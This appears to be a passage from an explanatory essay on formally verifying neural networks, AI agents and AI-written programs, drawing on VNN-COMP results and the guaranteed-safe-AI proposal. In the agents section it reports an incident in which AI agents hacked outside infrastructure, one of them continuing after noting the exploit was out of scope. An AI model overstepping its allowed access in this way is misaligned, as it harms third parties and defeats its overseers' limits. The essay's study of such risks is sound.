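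This is an agreement problem between a network and the constant function 0. More generally, two networks agree on some input exactly when their difference, which is also a network, outputs 0 on that input. If networks with fractional weights computed a market's supply and demand, one could therefore always decide whether the market had an equilibrium, even with real-number prices. These weights are known exactly, whereas the undecidable cases over the real numbers involved quantities that a program can only approximate.

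### Bound propagation

Practical tools avoid most of the cases by calculating limits on the output. The simplest method passes ranges from layer to layer. In the example, x + y and x − y both lie between −2 and 2, so a and b are each at most 2, and the output is at most 4. This limit is too loose to rule out an output of 2.5 because it allows a and b to both be 2, which can't happen, since a is 2 only when y = 1 and b is 2 only when y = −1.

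A better method passes formulas instead of ranges. For any s between −2 and 2, max(0, s) is never above the straight line s/2 + 1. This gives

a ≤ (x + y)/2 + 1 and b ≤ (x − y)/2 + 1

Adding the two cancels y, so the output is at most x + 2, and therefore at most 3. That is still above 2.5, so the tool splits the problem according to whether unit a is on:

- If a is off, the output is b, which is at most (x − y)/2 + 1, and so at most 2.
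- If a is on, the limit is (x + y) + (x − y)/2 + 1, which can be as high as 3. The tool has to split again. If b is on, the output is 2x, and if b is off, it is x + y. Both are at most 2.

This took three cases instead of four. In a large network, one calculation may settle an enormous number of cases. Without splitting, the method is fast and sound but incomplete, like other forms of abstract interpretation. Splitting lets it eventually settle every question about a network of these units, though it may need exponentially many splits.

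### What the tools can verify

An annual competition tests verification tools on neural networks from many applications. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for thirteen tools. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Tools earn 10 points for a right answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with splitting. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%, by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

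The winner's results varied widely between types of network:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Drone controller | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Power-grid settings | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
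| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Each of the collision-avoidance networks has 300 units, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of units that are on and off. Three tools still settled all 186 questions about the networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. When researchers first posed these questions, some took days to answer and some runs never finished.

In the drone questions, a neural network steers a drone with four rotors, and a function V measures how far the drone is from equilibrium. If V falls at a guaranteed rate from every state in a region, the drone must return to equilibrium, so nobody needs to follow its path. Each question covers a ring of states between two values of V. The tool proved the required condition for 68 rings and found a violation in the other 12. Whether a system reaches equilibrium is undecidable in general, but for this controller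 a suitable V reduces the question to one about a small feedforward network.

The usual property to verify for image classifiers is robustness, meaning that the network gives an image the same label after any small change to its pixels. Developers can train networks to make robustness easier to prove. One network from the competition labels 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly, and a tool proved that for 66.0% of the images the label stays correct when every pixel value shifts by up to 2/255. A network of the same design trained for shifts of up to 8/255 labels 57.2% of images correctly, and the tool proved robustness for 35.5%. Even with this training, 2,994 of 60,000 properties of such networks remained unsettled after 1,000 seconds each.

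The number of parameters doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner settled all 18 questions about VGG-16 but left 77 of 200 open for vision transformers about two thousand times smaller. Transformers multiply computed values together, and linear approximations fit products poorly. The paper explains that the benchmark's designers had already simplified these transformers, which have only two or three layers.

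A tool called ACT reported that all 200 transformer properties hold, and it received full marks. This is weak evidence that ACT is better than the winner, because the test's designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, so a program that always outputs "holds" might have scored just as well. The organisers also counted ten of ACT's answers about other networks as incorrect.

Certifying a false property is a worse error than leaving a question unanswered, since a verifier is useful only if it is sound. In 2025 the competition included 50 properties with hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT certified 12 of them and CORA certified 18. The organisers counted these answers as wrong only after allowing for rounding errors of up to one millionth, because the same counterexample can produce slightly different outputs on different hardware. In 2026 they counted one wrong answer by the winner.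 Ladner and colleagues describe a long-term goal of supporting "holds" verdicts with proofs that another program can check. A counterexample is already easy to check by running the network on it.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time and updates a fixed list of numbers after each symbol. If these numbers are exact fractions, two of them can store a Turing machine's tape, as two quantities of goods did in Chandra and Chandra's economy. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that such networks are Turing-complete, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide for every such network whether it accepts at least one input.

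Real networks store each number with a fixed number of bits. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, point out that a recurrent network with D numbers of k bits each has at most 2^(kD) states. For example, a network with 20 numbers of 15 bits has 300 bits of memory, and so at most 2^300 states. In principle, we can decide whether such a network ever accepts an input by searching the states it can reach.

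### Transformers

Most language models are transformers, which process all positions of a text together. At each position, a mechanism called attention scores every other position and draws information from those with high scores.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study whether a transformer that sorts texts into "accept" and "reject" accepts any text at all. Many verification tasks contain this question. To check that a transformer accepts only correctly formatted messages, for example, one has to rule out an incorrectly formatted message that it accepts. The answer depends on the precision of the arithmetic and the length of the text:

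| Arithmetic and text length | Does the transformer accept any text? |
|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic, any length | Undecidable |
| Bits grow with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable |
| Fixed number of bits, any length | Decidable, but not in polynomial time |
| At most n symbols | Decidable, and NP-complete when the cost is measured against n |

The undecidability proof uses a puzzle in which neighbouring tiles must match, in rows of increasing length. A text lists the tiles row by row, and attention compares each tile with its neighbour in the previous row, however far back in the text that is. This requires exact position numbers, but with a fixed number of bits the position codes must eventually repeat, and the construction no longer works.

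Fixed precision still leaves a very hard problem. Bergsträßer and colleagues study transformers in which attention picks out a single position. They give an example that accepts only texts listing the binary numbers from 0000 to 1111 in order, each followed by a letter:

0000a#0001b#0010a#0011b# …

A small transformer can check that a long list of binary numbers is in order, because it only has to compare each number with the next. With N binary digits, the list has 2ᴺ entries, which can represent the squares of a Turing machine's tape. A machine with that much tape can count to roughly 2^(2ᴺ) before it halts. The shortest text a small transformer accepts can therefore be doubly exponential in length.

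Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether two such transformers accept the same texts. Both problems are therefore among the hardest that a program can solve with exponential memory, and no fast algorithm for them exists, even if P = NP.

Deployed language models have a maximum text length, so the last row of the table applies to them. Questions about them are decidable, but a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 fragments. A verifier would have to check vast numbers of texts at once, as bound propagation does for images.

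### Agents

An agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model, carries out the actions in the model's output and returns the results to the model. Each call finishes, but the loop may run forever. An agent with unlimited file storage can act as a Turing machine, with the machine's table in the model's instructions and the tape in the files. At each step the model receives the current state and symbol, and outputs what to write and where to move.

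If an AI agent simulates a universal Turing machine and deletes a certain file when the machine halts, no algorithm can decide for every starting tape whether the agent will ever delete the file. To run the simulation, the model only has to look up rules in a table without mistakes. Limiting the agent's steps or storage makes the question decidable, but settling it by search would usually still take far too much computation.

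A separate program can often block specific actions, as with the dose limit on the medical pump, so there is no need to predict whether an agent will attempt them. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. One agent noted that an exploit of outside infrastructure was "outside intended scope", but concluded that it should continue because the task was impossible and other agents were doing it. The rule the agents broke is easy to state precisely: no connections to machines outside the test. A firewall that the agents cannot change or get around would enforce it.

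### AI-written programs with proofs

A firewall is ordinary software, and people have long known how to prove properties of such software. The main obstacle was the labour of writing the proofs, and AI models can now do much of it. A person writes a formal specification of what the program should do, and the model writes the program and a proof that the program meets the specification. A small, trusted program then checks the proof, so users don't have to trust the model.

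In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark reports that AI models using this method produced verified programs for 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny. Dafny's checker finds many proof steps by itself, while Lean proofs usually have to spell out more of them. Tegmark expected these rates to improve soon, so they probably understate what models can do at the end of 2026. Tegmark also describes a project to verify the messaging app Signal.

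Tegmark's broader proposal is to use a powerful network to write a conventional program with a proof of correctness, and then deploy only the program. This removes the need to verify the network, but it works only for tasks that a conventional program can perform. Nobody knows how to write a conventional program that can hold an open-ended conversation, for example.

AI also writes good software without proving it correct. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak used Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code to create a verifier, Vibecheck, in two months. It finished second in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 questions, and the organisers counted none of its answers as wrong. But this record is only test evidence, so when Vibecheck reports that a property holds, users have to trust code that nobody has proved correct.

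A machine-checked proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may be incomplete. Agarwal gives sorting as an example of software that people can prove correct, because one can show that the resulting list is in order for every input. But a program that always returns an empty list also meets this condition, so the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. This gap is easy to notice and close, but a messaging app's specification has to cover every way a message might leak, and a proof checker cannot detect a missing one.

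### Undecidability, cost and missing definitions

Suppose a device could instantly answer any precise question about a program, including whether it halts. Someone could ask it whether any text of up to 1,000 word fragments makes a language model reveal a certain password. But the device could not determine whether the model ever gives bad medical advice until someone defined bad advice for every possible conversation.

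Undecidability is the smallest obstacle to verifying a large deployed model, because the model is a finite system. It does matter for agents with unlimited storage and for anyone who wants one verifier to handle every possible system.

The computation required is a much larger obstacle. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion. Most properties in the competition also concern small changes to one given input rather than all inputs. Safeguards meant to require less computation face a similar obstacle. Großmann cites a proof by Ball and colleagues that for some language models, no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Such a filter is logically possible but would require too much computation.

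Verifying even a small network requires a precise definition of the property to be checked. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a cat, so researchers instead verify robustness, which means that the network's label stays the same after any small change to the image. A network that consistently labels a cat as a dog can still be robust. The sentence classifiers in the competition, some of which are meant to recognise when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, have a similar problem. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which the small network then classifies. The property covers every list in a box around several rewordings of a sentence. Many of these lists may not correspond to any sentence, so a refuted property doesn't always mean that the classifier mishandles something a person could write. A proof covers other rewordings only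 if their lists also fall inside the box.

Großmann divides the difficulty with a general assistant into three parts. People have to choose what the system should aim for, find out what humans want and what the system's actions will cause, and deal with values that change over time, partly under the influence of AI. Choosing the aim can be contentious even for a narrow task. Großmann cites an attempt to remove bias from numerical representations of words. The attempt deleted the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". Calculation cannot determine which associations are stereotypes and which are part of a word's meaning.

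Großmann also argues that people must set the target in advance. If they infer misalignment from bad outcomes, they can call almost any harm unintended. This is a good reason to write specifications, even incomplete ones. Many useful safety rules, such as a maximum dose or a list of permitted actions, are already precise. For these rules, the main questions are how much effort a proof takes and whether its assumptions are true.

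### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Tegmark and others proposed a general approach with three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification according to the model. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency allocated £59 million to a similar programme called Safeguarded AI.

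The power-grid questions in the competition are a small example. A network predicts how much each generator should produce for a given demand. The model of the world is a set of equations for the flow of electricity. The specification requires that any violations of the grid's limits, such as the maximum power on a line, stay within a tolerance for every demand in a certain range. The winner proved this for 62 of the 69 questions and found counterexamples for six.

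The main argument for this approach is that people can rely on the proof without trusting the AI system. The system can be too complex for anyone to understand, and it may even have written the proof, as long as a reliable checker accepts the proof. Unlike test results, a proof also covers situations nobody thought to test.

Critics object that the proof is about the model of the world, not the world itself. The competition offers several examples of the gap:

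- In the drone questions, a neural network that imitates the drone's motion takes the place of the drone. If the imitation is wrong in some state, the drone may not return to rest even though V falls in the model.
- Another set of questions is about a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. A second network generates the images from the aircraft's position and direction and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The proofs cover only images that this second network can produce. A real camera might record snow or a parked vehicle.
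- The people who designed the power-grid questions acknowledge that their variations in demand do not exactly match physical laws.
- Many tools prove properties of a network that calculates with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds at every step.

Engineers have always faced this problem. A calculation that a bridge will hold is also about a model, and people use bridges because the models have a long record of success and generous safety margins. A formal proof at least makes its assumptions explicit, so people can test them separately. Some gaps can also be closed, as when the verifier PyRAT accounts for rounding errors when it runs on an ordinary processor.

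This reply works well for power grids and drones, whose physics people understand and can measure, but it is much weaker for systems whose effects depend on people or on undiscovered facts. Großmann gives the example of an AI system that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. This may be harmless given current knowledge, but if a new pathogen turns out to use a closely related binding mechanism, the same work could help someone make a weapon. A proof that the system never contributes to such harm would need a model that includes the pathogen before anyone knows it exists.

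The approach is therefore most promising where the model of the world can be small and testable. A grid operator can compare predicted power flows with measured ones every second and switch to a simpler controller when they differ. For an assistant that advises millions of people, nobody has a model of its effects on society accurate enough to support a proof, or a measurement that would reliably reveal an error in the model before harm occurred.
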